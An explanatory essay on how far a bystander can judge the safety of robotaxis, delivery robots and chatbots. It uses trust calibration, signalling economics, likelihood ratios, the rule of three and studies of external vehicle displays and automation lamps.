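# What a Bystander Can Verify About the Safety of Robotaxis, Delivery Robots and Chatbots

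## What does it mean for a bystander to verify that an agent is safe?

For a bystander, verifying that an agent is safe means working out from the outside how much confidence it deserves. Robotaxis carry passengers with no human driver on board, delivery robots bring food and parcels along streets and pavements, and chatbots answer questions, sometimes on behalf of a shop, a bank or an airline. An engineer at the company can read the logs and replay a failure in simulation, and a regulator can demand documents. A bystander can do none of this, but still has to decide whether to step into the road near a robot, get into a robotaxi or believe a chatbot's answer.

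A pedestrian reaches a crossing without traffic lights as a robotaxi approaches with nobody in the driver's seat. She can see that the car is slowing, that it carries a company's name and sensors, and perhaps that a light or display has come on. On her phone, she may be able to look up whether the operator holds a permit for the city, which crashes it has reported, and what the company claims about its record. But she has to take somebody's word for whether the software has registered her as a person about to cross, whether the car is running the same version that produced last year's figures, and whether the company reported every crash it should have.

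A person can observe some things, look up others, and must take the rest on trust. This is also true of a chatbot. A user can observe the answer and its tone, and can look up who runs the service and what the developer has published about it, but must trust that the published tests resemble the question just asked.

The boundaries between these groups are blurry. A bystander can look up a permit in a public register, but the register shows only that an authority issued it. The bystander still has to trust that the authority examined the car's braking in the rain first, and most facts that can be looked up depend on trust in a similar way. Items can also move from one group to another. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the everyday advice that a customer whose mechanic says a part needs replacing should ask for the old part to be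 put in the trunk of the car. The customer can then see that the mechanic did replace something, and one who knows a little about cars can also see whether the old part was worn out. A rule that makes robotaxi operators publish their crashes works in a similar way, since it lets the public look up something they previously had to take on trust.

### Bystanders, agents and calibrated trust

A bystander here is anyone an agent affects, whether as a passer-by, passenger, customer or user, who has neither expertise in it nor inside access to it. An agent is an AI system that acts or answers on its own in public use. A signal is anything a bystander can perceive or look up that someone offers, or the bystander takes, as evidence of safety, such as a badge on a door, a permit number, a crash rate, a smooth stop or a confident tone.

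Long before robotaxis, engineers working on autopilots and factory controls took up the question of what a bystander should do with signals. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent can be a person or a machine. The paper calls trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities, overtrust when it exceeds them, and distrust when it falls short of them. Later writers mostly prefer "undertrust" to "distrust", and *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) uses "undertrust" for the rejection of a system that is in fact safe and reliable.

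Lee and See cite examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, which undermined the controllers' potential benefit. At the crossing, overtrust means stepping in front of a car that will not stop. Undertrust can also cause harm, for instance if someone turns down a robotaxi and accepts a lift from an exhausted friend.

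*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) points out that a driver who overtrusts an automated car endangers other road users as well. But the older research on trust is mostly about operators, who decide whether to switch the automation on. I think the concept also applies to pedestrians, who make no such decision, because Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A pedestrian can trust or distrust the car even when her only choices are to cross now or wait.

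Trust can be right overall and still lack two other properties that Lee and See describe, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust separates better systems from worse ones. Somebody who trusts every robotaxi company about equally may be right on average and still have no basis for choosing between two of them. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the particular function and moment. A chatbot that translates menus well may be poor on drug doses, and a car that drives well on a dry afternoon may do worse in fog, so a single level of trust in "the chatbot" or "the car" is too coarse.

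Trust also differs from trustworthiness. Haritz and colleagues treat trust as the user's attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the system, and a company can increase trust without making the system more trustworthy. People who cannot check whether a system is correct have to judge it by what they can see, a condition that Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, call epistemic dependence. In their study, 157 people took part in a simulated course-planning session with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and in some an AI assistant caught the mistake. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule. Those who had seen a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to come back, but catching the mistake did not significantly increase trust in the AI assistant.

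It was reasonable for people to think less of the assistant after a visible mistake, but surprisingly, a useful correction hardly changed their opinion. Each of the six versions of the session had only about 26 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain in their opinion of the assistant, and course planning is very different from traffic. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that people will judge a system on its merits without help.

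### Three claims that people run together

"It's a licensed robotaxi, it stopped for me, they're safe." That sentence contains three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is about the agent's identity and status, such as that it is a driverless car from a certain company operating under a certain permit, or that it is a program and not a human clerk. An accurate label or register can settle this, but a correctly labelled agent can still be dangerous.

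Another claim is about how the agent behaved this time, for example that the car stopped or that the chatbot gave the right opening hours. The bystander is often the best witness to this, at least when she can recognise a mistake, which she frequently can't do with a chatbot's medical or legal answer.

The claim that the car is safe is about how often such agents do harm. Calculating that rate requires a count of harms and a measure of exposure, meaning the miles, trips or conversations over which the harms occurred. Ten crashes are alarming over a thousand miles but very few over a billion. Judging the rate also requires a comparison, usually with the record of human drivers or workers under comparable conditions. A bystander at a crossing can't see any of this. At best, she can look it up and trust whoever did the counting.

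### Why safety is hard to see

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a buyer cannot judge what is for sale. Buyers can judge some qualities before purchase and others through use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot evaluate in normal use and which remain expensive to judge even after purchase. Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, illustrate all three kinds with a restaurant. A diner can read the price on the menu and learn the taste by eating, but cannot confirm even after the meal that the ingredients were organic. A robotaxi passenger can similarly check the fare before the ride and feel how smooth the ride is. A low risk of a fatal crash is more like the organic ingredients, since a passenger would expect a thousand uneventful rides from a very safe car and also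 from a considerably less safe one.

Other customers' reviews are of limited help. Lantzy and colleagues analysed 158 online reviews and found that reviews of doctors and mechanics contained more unsupported claims than reviews of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners. Reviewers can report that a doctor was on time, but they have little basis for saying that the doctor was competent. Passengers have similarly little basis for rating a robotaxi's safety.

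The fit with credence goods is imperfect. Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that, in the standard cases, one expert both diagnoses the problem and sells the cure, and the customer can tell afterwards whether the cure was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. The expert is therefore tempted to sell too much. With an AI agent, the worry is mostly about too little care, which is closer to the older problem of hidden quality.

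Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described that problem in the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price, and owners of good cars keep them off the market. In Akerlof's example, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer. At any price *p* in that range, owners offer only cars they value at *p* or less, so the average value of those cars to their owners is *p*/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 3/2 × *p*/2 to a buyer, or three quarters of the price. Nobody buys, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

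Akerlof's point about incentives also applies to robotaxis. When the public judges companies by their average, a careful company shares the credit for its care with every careless one. Akerlof lists institutions that counteract this, including guarantees, licences and brand names. Brand names help because disappointed customers can stop buying, which a pedestrian who never bought anything can't do.

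A good seller might instead try to stand out. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that this works only if the signal costs good sellers less than bad ones. In Spence's example, one kind of worker is worth 1 to an employer and the other 2, and each unit of schooling costs the weaker worker 1 and the stronger worker 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. The stronger worker spends 0.75 to gain 1 and enrols. The weaker worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain and doesn't enrol. The employer can therefore use the certificate to tell them apart, even though schooling makes neither more productive. If the employer requires less than 1 unit, both enrol, and the certificate no longer distinguishes them.

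A safety badge that any company can get by paying a fee and filling out a form does not distinguish careful companies from careless ones. A badge that requires millions of miles of good records may do so, because a careless operator would find such records hard to produce. Spence's employer learns how productive a worker is after hiring them, and then revises any mistaken belief about certificates. A pedestrian can't correct a mistaken belief about badges this way, because they never learn how safe the passing car was.

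### The likelihood ratio

A signal's worth depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears with safe agents divided by how often it appears with unsafe ones. A signal with a ratio of 1 carries no information about whether an agent is safe, even if it looks official.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of agents are unsafe, and that 90% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones carry a certain mark. The ratio of those two rates is 90/60, or 1.5. Out of 1,000 agents, 810 of the 900 safe ones and 60 of the 100 unsafe ones carry the mark, so 60 of the 870 marked agents are unsafe, or about 7%. Seeing the mark therefore lowers the chance that an agent is unsafe from 10% to about 7%, probably a much smaller drop than most people would expect from a mark that nine out of ten safe agents carry.

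The calculation is quicker in odds. Before the bystander sees the mark, the odds are 9 to 1 that the agent is safe. Seeing the mark multiplies those odds by 1.5, giving 13.5 to 1, which is the same 7% chance that the agent is unsafe. The table compares this mark with three others. All four are invented, and 10% of agents are unsafe in each case.

| Safe agents with the mark | Unsafe agents with the mark | Likelihood ratio | Chance of "unsafe" if the mark is there | Chance of "unsafe" if it is missing |
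|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 90% | 9% | 10 | 1% | 50% |
| 20% | 2% | 10 | 1% | 12% |

The last column shows the chance that an agent without the mark is unsafe. For the 1.5 mark, that chance is 31%, so the absence of a weak mark can be more informative than its presence. The mark in the bottom row is good evidence of safety when an agent has it, but its absence means very little because most safe agents lack it too.

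A mark's effect also depends on what share of agents are unsafe to begin with. If half were unsafe, the same mark with a ratio of 1.5 would lower the chance that an agent is unsafe only to 40%. Each ratio applies to a particular harm. Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, a mark for careful handling of personal data could be strong evidence against leaks but no evidence about collisions, where its ratio would be 1.

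A bystander can learn more from several signals than from one, but only if each adds information the others don't. Two independent marks, each with a ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of 2.25, which lowers the 10% chance to just under 5%. If the second body gives its mark to everyone who holds the first, the chance stays at 7%, the same as with the first mark alone.

The share of unsafe agents that carry the signal is the difficult number to get. Companies advertise the marks they hold but not that they are unsafe, so someone has to find the unsafe agents by other means and then check what they were displaying. This share also matters when the signal is behaviour. A robotaxi that stops for a pedestrian gives her a signal, but a fairly bad robotaxi would also stop nearly every time, so the ratio for a single good stop is very close to 1.

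## How much can one person learn from their own encounters?

One good stop at a crossing is very weak evidence of safety. A regular passenger's hundreds of uneventful rides are stronger evidence, but such evidence builds up very slowly when the harm in question is rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose every ride carries the same small chance *p* of a crash, and one ride has no influence on the next. The chance of finishing one ride without a crash is 1 − *p*, and the chance of finishing *n* rides in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the luckier a passenger would have to be to get a clean run of that length. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

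(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true chance were any higher, a crash would already have happened with a probability of more than 95%. So 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%. The paper gives the rule for series of more than 30 operations. At 30, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, compared with an exact bound of 9.5%, and it overstates the bound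 more for shorter series.

For a passenger with 500 crash-free rides, the upper bound on the crash rate is 3/500, or one crash in 167 rides. Most people wouldn't want to ride in a car even ten times safer than that.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to deaths. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. By the same method, a single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.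 Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars injure people no more often.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the bell curve to get their estimates of billions of miles, and the bell curve is inaccurate when crashes are few. The figure of 275 million miles doesn't depend on the bell curve, because it comes from the exact probability of driving a given distance with no deaths.

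### One passenger's 500 rides

Another objection is that the rule ignores what a person knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should combine a clean record with what they already know, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". The passenger with 500 clean rides knows that cars in general do not crash every 167 rides, so she would be wrong to treat that bound as her best guess. It is more useful to ask how far her rides should shift her belief from one plausible crash rate towards another.

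*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives two such rates for crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police. Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 of these crashes per million driverless miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. If each of the 500 rides is five miles long, the passenger has covered 2,500 miles. She should expect 0.0032 crashes at the lower rate and about 0.010 at the higher rate. Her chance of seeing no crash is therefore 99.7% at the lower rate and 99.0% at the higher one. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.007.

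If she initially thought there was a 10% chance that the cars crash at the higher rate, her 500 rides should bring that down to 9.9%. For a likelihood ratio of 10, she would need about 830,000 miles without a crash. That would take her about 227 years at two rides a day, and even the safer car would have only about a one in three chance of driving that far without crashing. This calculation is approximate, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in those crashes had nobody inside, and the rate for cars with passengers may differ somewhat.

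She would learn much more from a crash than from the absence of one. One crash in 2,500 miles is about three times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it should raise her probability that the higher rate is correct from 10% to about 26%. The lower rate would still be more likely.

### Faults that show up quickly

Some faults are far more common than crashes. A delivery robot may block the kerb ramp at one crossing in 20, or a service agent may misread one order number in 20. The chance of not seeing such a fault in 59 encounters is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so somebody who has 59 encounters of the right kind has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

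| How often the fault appears | Encounters needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time needed at two encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 1 week |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 1 month |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 years |
| 1 in 156,250 (a crash on a five-mile ride, at Waymo's rate) | about 468,000 | about 640 years |

A neighbour who passes the same delivery robots every day can become a good judge of whether they block the pavement, but she will probably never learn from experience how often they injure someone.

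A person can also learn about a fault only from encounters in which it could appear. A passenger can take thousands of rides without coming up behind a stopped school bus, and she learns nothing from those rides about whether the car would wait for one.

A person who sees a fault once in 59 encounters also learns little about how common it is. At 95% confidence, the rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 11. She knows the fault exists, which may be reason enough to keep a distance or complain, but she needs several more sightings before she can say much about the rate.

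### Why chatbots are harder

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and that each has the same chance of failure, which Stine and Foster's textbook *Statistics for Business* calls "a constant probability". Rides in one city come fairly close to this. Questions to a chatbot usually don't, because some are much harder than others.

Suppose a user has asked 200 questions and every answer was right, but 190 of the questions were easy, such as requests to translate a menu, and only ten were about drug doses. All 200 answers together give an upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate. For drug doses alone, the user has ten trials, and the exact upper bound is 26%. The 190 easy questions hardly help to lower that bound, unless the user has reason to think that the error rates for the two kinds of question are related.

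The developer may also have replaced the model partway through. If that happened after question 150, only the last 50 answers came from the present model, and the overall bound rises to about 6%. If three of those 50 were about drug doses, the bound for drug doses is 63%, so the user knows almost nothing about how safe the model is on that topic. Users seem not to allow for model changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that many assume by default that an update is an improvement.

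All of this assumes that the user recognises a wrong answer. If a chatbot is wrong once in 20 answers and she notices only a quarter of its mistakes, she notices an error once in 80 answers, and needs 239 answers instead of 59 for a 95% chance of catching one. She may also take a wrong answer as a correction of her own view. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans faces in 160 rounds each and asked them to estimate the chance that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then called the person "more likely" over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. They moved furthest toward the AI's answer when it contradicted an estimate they had been nearly certain of. That can be sensible when the AI is accurate. But a user who defers whenever a chatbot disagrees with her will rarely notice its errors, so if she remembers none,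 that is partly because she deferred.

### How people react to the errors they do see

People often react strongly when they see an automated system make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of this reaction. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real applicants went on to do. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

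The model did better than the participants in all five studies, and choosing it would have earned them more. Yet people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model was 3.04 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing how far off their own forecasts were did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

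It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model, since they had probably expected smaller errors from one that "thoughtful analysts" had built. But switching to a worse forecaster was a mistake. A passenger who gives up robotaxis after one clumsy turn and goes back to a tired friend's car may be making the same mistake, if the friend is more likely to crash. People do not always forgive humans so easily, though. In the course-planning experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants trusted the human adviser less after a single oversight, even though it was corrected before it did any harm.

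Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tracked trust over a longer series of answers. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a stated confidence level, and bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but given with high confidence. That group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group whose AI behaved normally throughout. Their bets were still low after question 40, though the AI had long been back to normal, and they earned less as a result.

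The first drop made sense. In normal operation the AI never gave a wrong answer with more than 55% confidence, so five wrong answers at 70% or more were a sign that something had broken. The slow recovery is harder to justify, though participants could not know that the fault was gone for good. When the AI gave bad answers only in mathematics or only in trivia, participants lowered their bets on both kinds of question. They lowered them more on the kind that had gone wrong, but the difference was smaller than the AI's record warranted.

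One error had much less effect. When Dhuliawala and colleagues included a single confidently wrong answer, bets fell by about half a cent, which was not statistically significant. Three wrong answers produced a clear drop. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found a similar pattern with robots on construction-style tasks. After one failure, 90% of participants were willing to let the robot try again, compared with 63% after two. With chatbots, reactions to one error vary widely between people. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted what users said after a chatbot had made something up. About 18% expressed a loss of trust, 20% accepted that AI can make mistakes, and 20% said their trust would depend on how it performed afterwards.

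In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), users' trust also rose as they watched an AI system perform accurately, and fell on the next task after they had relied on it and done worse as a result. When errors are rare, it is roughly right for trust to rise slowly and fall sharply. For the passenger, 500 quiet rides justified a shift by a factor of only 1.007, while one crash justified a threefold shift. But in the betting and forecasting experiments, errors were frequent and participants learned the right answer every time, so a few dozen trials were informative. People who judge robotaxis the same way will probably gain confidence from quiet rides much faster than the rides justify.

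The public can react to a single event too. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and later a robotaxi from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. According to Teoh and colleagues, those two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US Governors Highway Safety Association, told the public to judge such cars on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. That is good advice about a fleet with a long record, but weaker for a new one. Human drivers cover about 92 million miles for every death, so a fleet with the same death rate would have only about a 3% chance of killing somebody in its first 3 million miles. If a new fleet did kill somebody that early, people would be right to take it seriously.

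## Do a vehicle's or robot's movements and lights show that it is safe?

For a pedestrian waiting to cross, whether an approaching robotaxi will stop for her is usually a more urgent question than how often robotaxis crash. The car's movements, and any lights or displays it has, can help her tell.

Pedestrians used vehicles' movements to judge whether it was safe to cross long before there were driverless vehicles. *Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (2026) lists cues from earlier studies, including whether a vehicle is braking or accelerating, how large the gaps between vehicles are, how dense the traffic is and how soon a vehicle would reach the pedestrian. With a human driver, people can also look for eye contact or a wave. Designers have tried to replace these signals with external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), which include text and symbols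 on the car, projections, flashing lights, robotic eyes and sounds.

A cue can indicate the vehicle's mode (whether software or a person is driving), its intention (what it is about to do) or detection (whether it has registered a particular person). No cue in the table shows how often the machine fails.

| Cue | What it can indicate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Intention to give way | Whether the car is slowing for her or for something else, such as a parked van |
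| Stopping well short of her path | Intention, and to some extent detection | Whether the car will stay where it is |
| Smooth braking | That the car reacted early | How it copes with a person it notices late |
| A hum or chime | That a vehicle is near, and sometimes its intention | Whom the sound is meant for |
| A turquoise lamp | Mode | Intention and detection |
| A symbol or text on a display | Intention, or detection if the maker designed it for that | Whether the car will do what the display indicates |
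| A face, name or voice | Nothing, unless the maker ties it to what the car is doing | Mode, intention and detection |

### Movement compared with displays

Movement seems to matter most of these cues. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites research showing that pedestrians decide mainly by a vehicle's speed, distance and rolling motion, including the slight rock backwards at the end of an ordinary stop. It also cites research in which displays shortened crossings by about one second, and adds that one could argue this isn't worth the cost of the technology.

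A vehicle's appearance has a more limited effect. *Pedestrian road-crossing willingness as a function of vehicle automation* (2019) compared a futuristic-looking vehicle with an ordinary-looking one. At certain distances, when the vehicle's behaviour alone did not make its intent clear, people were less confident about crossing in front of the futuristic one.

People say that a display would change their behaviour. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) surveyed 153 people about crossing in front of a fully driverless car. Without a display, 41% said they would wait for the car to stop before crossing, compared with 30% with a display. About 22% said they would cross once the car slowed down, with or without a display. The respondents were imagining the crossing, and people may act differently on a real street.

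Less waiting is not necessarily an improvement. *External human-machine interfaces on automated vehicles* (De Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes safety, which means not crossing when it is unsafe, from efficiency, which means crossing when it is safe. A display that gets people to set off earlier makes crossing more efficient when the display is right, but less safe when it is wrong. This risk is hard to design away because pedestrians hardly need a display once they can see the car braking. The display helps most before then, when they have nothing to check it against.

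Most of this research uses surveys or simulators. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) describes a test in Japan with a real automated vehicle. Participants used the display, the vehicle's motion and position, and their own judgment to decide whether to cross. A controller at the roadside could stop the vehicle remotely. Over three days, the vehicle never malfunctioned and nobody crossed unsafely, so the test can't show what people do when a display is wrong.

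### When the display is wrong

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, studied this question in virtual reality. Each of 18 participants completed 12 trials in which a driverless car approached at 30 km/h from 39 metres away, so it would reach them in less than five seconds if it didn't slow down. A green figure on the front meant that the car would stop, and a yellow hand meant that it would drive on. The display was always right for nine participants and wrong once, in the ninth trial, for the other nine. Some of those nine saw the green figure on a car that drove on, and the others saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped.

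In the 207 trials with a correct display, everyone followed it. In the nine faulty trials, everyone waited, so nobody walked in front of a moving car. Ratings of trust in the display, confidence in the car and perceived safety fell sharply in the faulty trial and recovered in the next one. Afterwards, at least seven of the nine people who had seen the fault said the car had behaved as they expected.

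Holländer and colleagues treat the quick recovery as a possible sign of overtrust. It could also be reasonable, because the participants had seen the display be right eight times out of nine and had coped with the one error. The participants' failure to report the fault is more worrying, although the question was about the car, not the display.

The experiment was also too small to show that pedestrians would be safe. The two kinds of fault alternated between participants, so only four or five people faced the dangerous one, in which the car showed a green figure but drove on. Even if all five stayed on the kerb, the true share of people who would step out could be as high as 45%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

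*External Human-Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020) reports a larger test, in which 35% of participants in a pedestrian simulator walked onto the road the first time the display failed. The paper concludes that displays with advance information encourage people to cross early, and that people may rely too much on the display and too little on the vehicle itself. The smaller study is consistent with this result, because if 35% of people would step out, there is about a 12% chance that none of five would.

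Neither figure applies directly to a real street. Holländer and colleagues note that people may take more risks when no car can hurt them, but also that pedestrians on real streets have more distractions, including their phones. They also cite evidence that some people take a display as an instruction to cross, while others take it as a sign of what the car is about to do. Taking it as an instruction is more dangerous, because a display on one car gives no information about a second car in the next lane.

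### Turquoise lamps

A turquoise lamp indicates only that software is driving. The engineering body SAE International first issued J3134, its guidelines for these lamps, in May 2019 and revised them in December 2025. The guidelines are a recommended practice, so they are binding only where a law adopts them. SAE also defines the levels of automation that lamp rules refer to. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away while the system is on but must take over when alerted. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4.

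Mercedes-Benz uses turquoise lamps with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. In January 2024 the California Highway Patrol announced an experimental permit for the lamps, to study how other road users interact with them. According to Motor1's *Mercedes' New Automated Driving Indicator Lights Are Genius. Here's Why*, the California permit covered test vehicles for an initial two years, while Nevada's covers production cars of model year 2026. Mercedes-Benz also has a special exemption in Germany, and says the lamps help the police see whether a driver is allowed to do something other than drive.

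A general US rule is still a draft. EconoTimes reports that on 23 October 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, proposed to allow cyan lamps on automated vehicles. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a car could have four to eight steady lamps, which would come on only when nobody is expected to watch the road, and that carmakers would not have to install them.

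Work on a United Nations regulation is at a similar stage. In June 2026, GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, listed draft specifications that made front and rear lamps mandatory. The working draft of 7 September, from the lighting experts' group GTB, sets requirements for lamps "if fitted" and tentatively lets countries prohibit them. Another proposal that GlobalAutoRegs listed that day gives the reasons for having lamps as social acceptance, traffic management and enforcement, and a clear passage for emergency vehicles, but does not include helping pedestrians decide when to cross.

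China has more experience with such lights than any other country, and they have caused problems there. Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026) describes how carmakers, starting with Li Auto in 2022, put blue lights on cars with driver-assistance systems. From 27 July 2026 the government barred the lights on new models. A state-affiliated standards institute said that they caused glare and that other drivers were more likely to cut in front of cars with the lights or follow those cars closely. Zeng Qinglin, who runs the car brand Yijing, said drivers cut in deliberately because they assume the system will brake. A light that correctly shows the mode can therefore still make a road more dangerous if other people take advantage of it.

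Blue lights were also fitted to cars whose drivers still had to watch the road. Smith had warned about this in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, after seeing similar lights on Level 2 cars in Chinese showrooms. If such cars show turquoise, Smith argues, a police officer who sees somebody asleep behind the wheel can no longer tell whether that person should be watching the road. According to 央广网's *“小蓝灯”乱象被规范 智驾ADS标志灯迎来新国标* (2026), more than 70% of passenger cars in China this year have Level 2 features, while the first Level 3 models are only being trialled in certain areas. A blue light on a private car there has therefore nearly always meant that the driver was supposed to be paying attention.

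China's draft replacement standard would allow the lamps only on cars with Level 3 systems or higher, the state news agency reported in 新华网's *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026). The lamps would be blue-green and would switch on and off automatically with the system. 刘 (2026), in *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标！L3级及以上自动驾驶拟启用蓝绿色标志灯*, reports a proposed start in January 2028, with comments open until 19 December 2026. The Chinese wording leaves it unclear whether the lamps would be required or optional on Level 3 cars.

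None of these rules requires robotaxis to have a turquoise lamp in December 2026, so a pedestrian can't assume that a human is driving a car without one. Where the law bars Level 2 cars from using the lamp, she can be fairly sure that software is driving when it is lit. But the lamp would light up the same way on a car with poor software, so it is almost no evidence that the car is safe.

### Faces, names and robots in charge

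刘 reports that the Chinese draft would also stop a car's lights from forming human or animal faces with expressions. Holländer and colleagues mention the Semcon Smiling Car, a concept car with a smile on its front grille to show pedestrians that it is safe to cross. The smile works like any other display if it appears only when the car is stopping, but otherwise it only makes the car look friendly.

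Friendly features can make people trust a car more without improving its driving. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley had people use a driving simulator with an ordinary car, an automated car, or a comparable automated car with a name, a gender and a voice. A summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust*, reports that people with the human-like car trusted it more, had a calmer heart rate during a simulated accident and blamed the car less for the accident. The participants were inside the car, so the effect on a passer-by may be different. Any company can give its car a name and a voice, whatever the quality of its software, so these features meet none of Spence's conditions for an informative signal. The same is true of a delivery robot's first name and cartoon eyes.

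People may follow a robot in an emergency even after seeing it perform badly. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had each participant follow a robot in an ordinary task, and it guided half of them poorly. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and all 26 participants followed the robot when it offered to show them the way out.

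This is almost the opposite of what happened in the forecasting experiments, where people gave up on a model after seeing it make errors. Those people had time to think and their own forecasts to fall back on, whereas people in a smoky building may be readier to follow anything that seems to be leading them out. However, The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists less alarming explanations that the researchers considered. The participants may have known they were in no real danger, or may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. They were also young university students, who may trust technology more than other people.

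The only way the researchers found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Politeness might explain part of this too, but the result suggests that people do not reliably use a machine's visible mistakes to protect themselves.

### What a pedestrian can infer from a stopped car

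Movement is still useful because a single observation can be strong evidence of what a car will do next, even if it is almost no evidence of whether the car is safe in general. Suppose, with invented figures, that an approaching car is equally likely to stop or drive on. Of the cars that will stop, 95% are visibly braking 20 metres away, compared with 5% of those that will drive on. Visible braking then has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises the chance that this car will stop from 50% to 95%. A single good stop still has a likelihood ratio very close to 1 for whether the car is safe in general.

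Braking also makes the situation less dangerous, which a display can't do by itself. With the same braking force, a car stops from 15 km/h in a quarter of the distance it needs from 30 km/h, and it does less harm if it hits somebody. So a pedestrian who waits for the car to slow down is safer even if she misjudges what it will do next.

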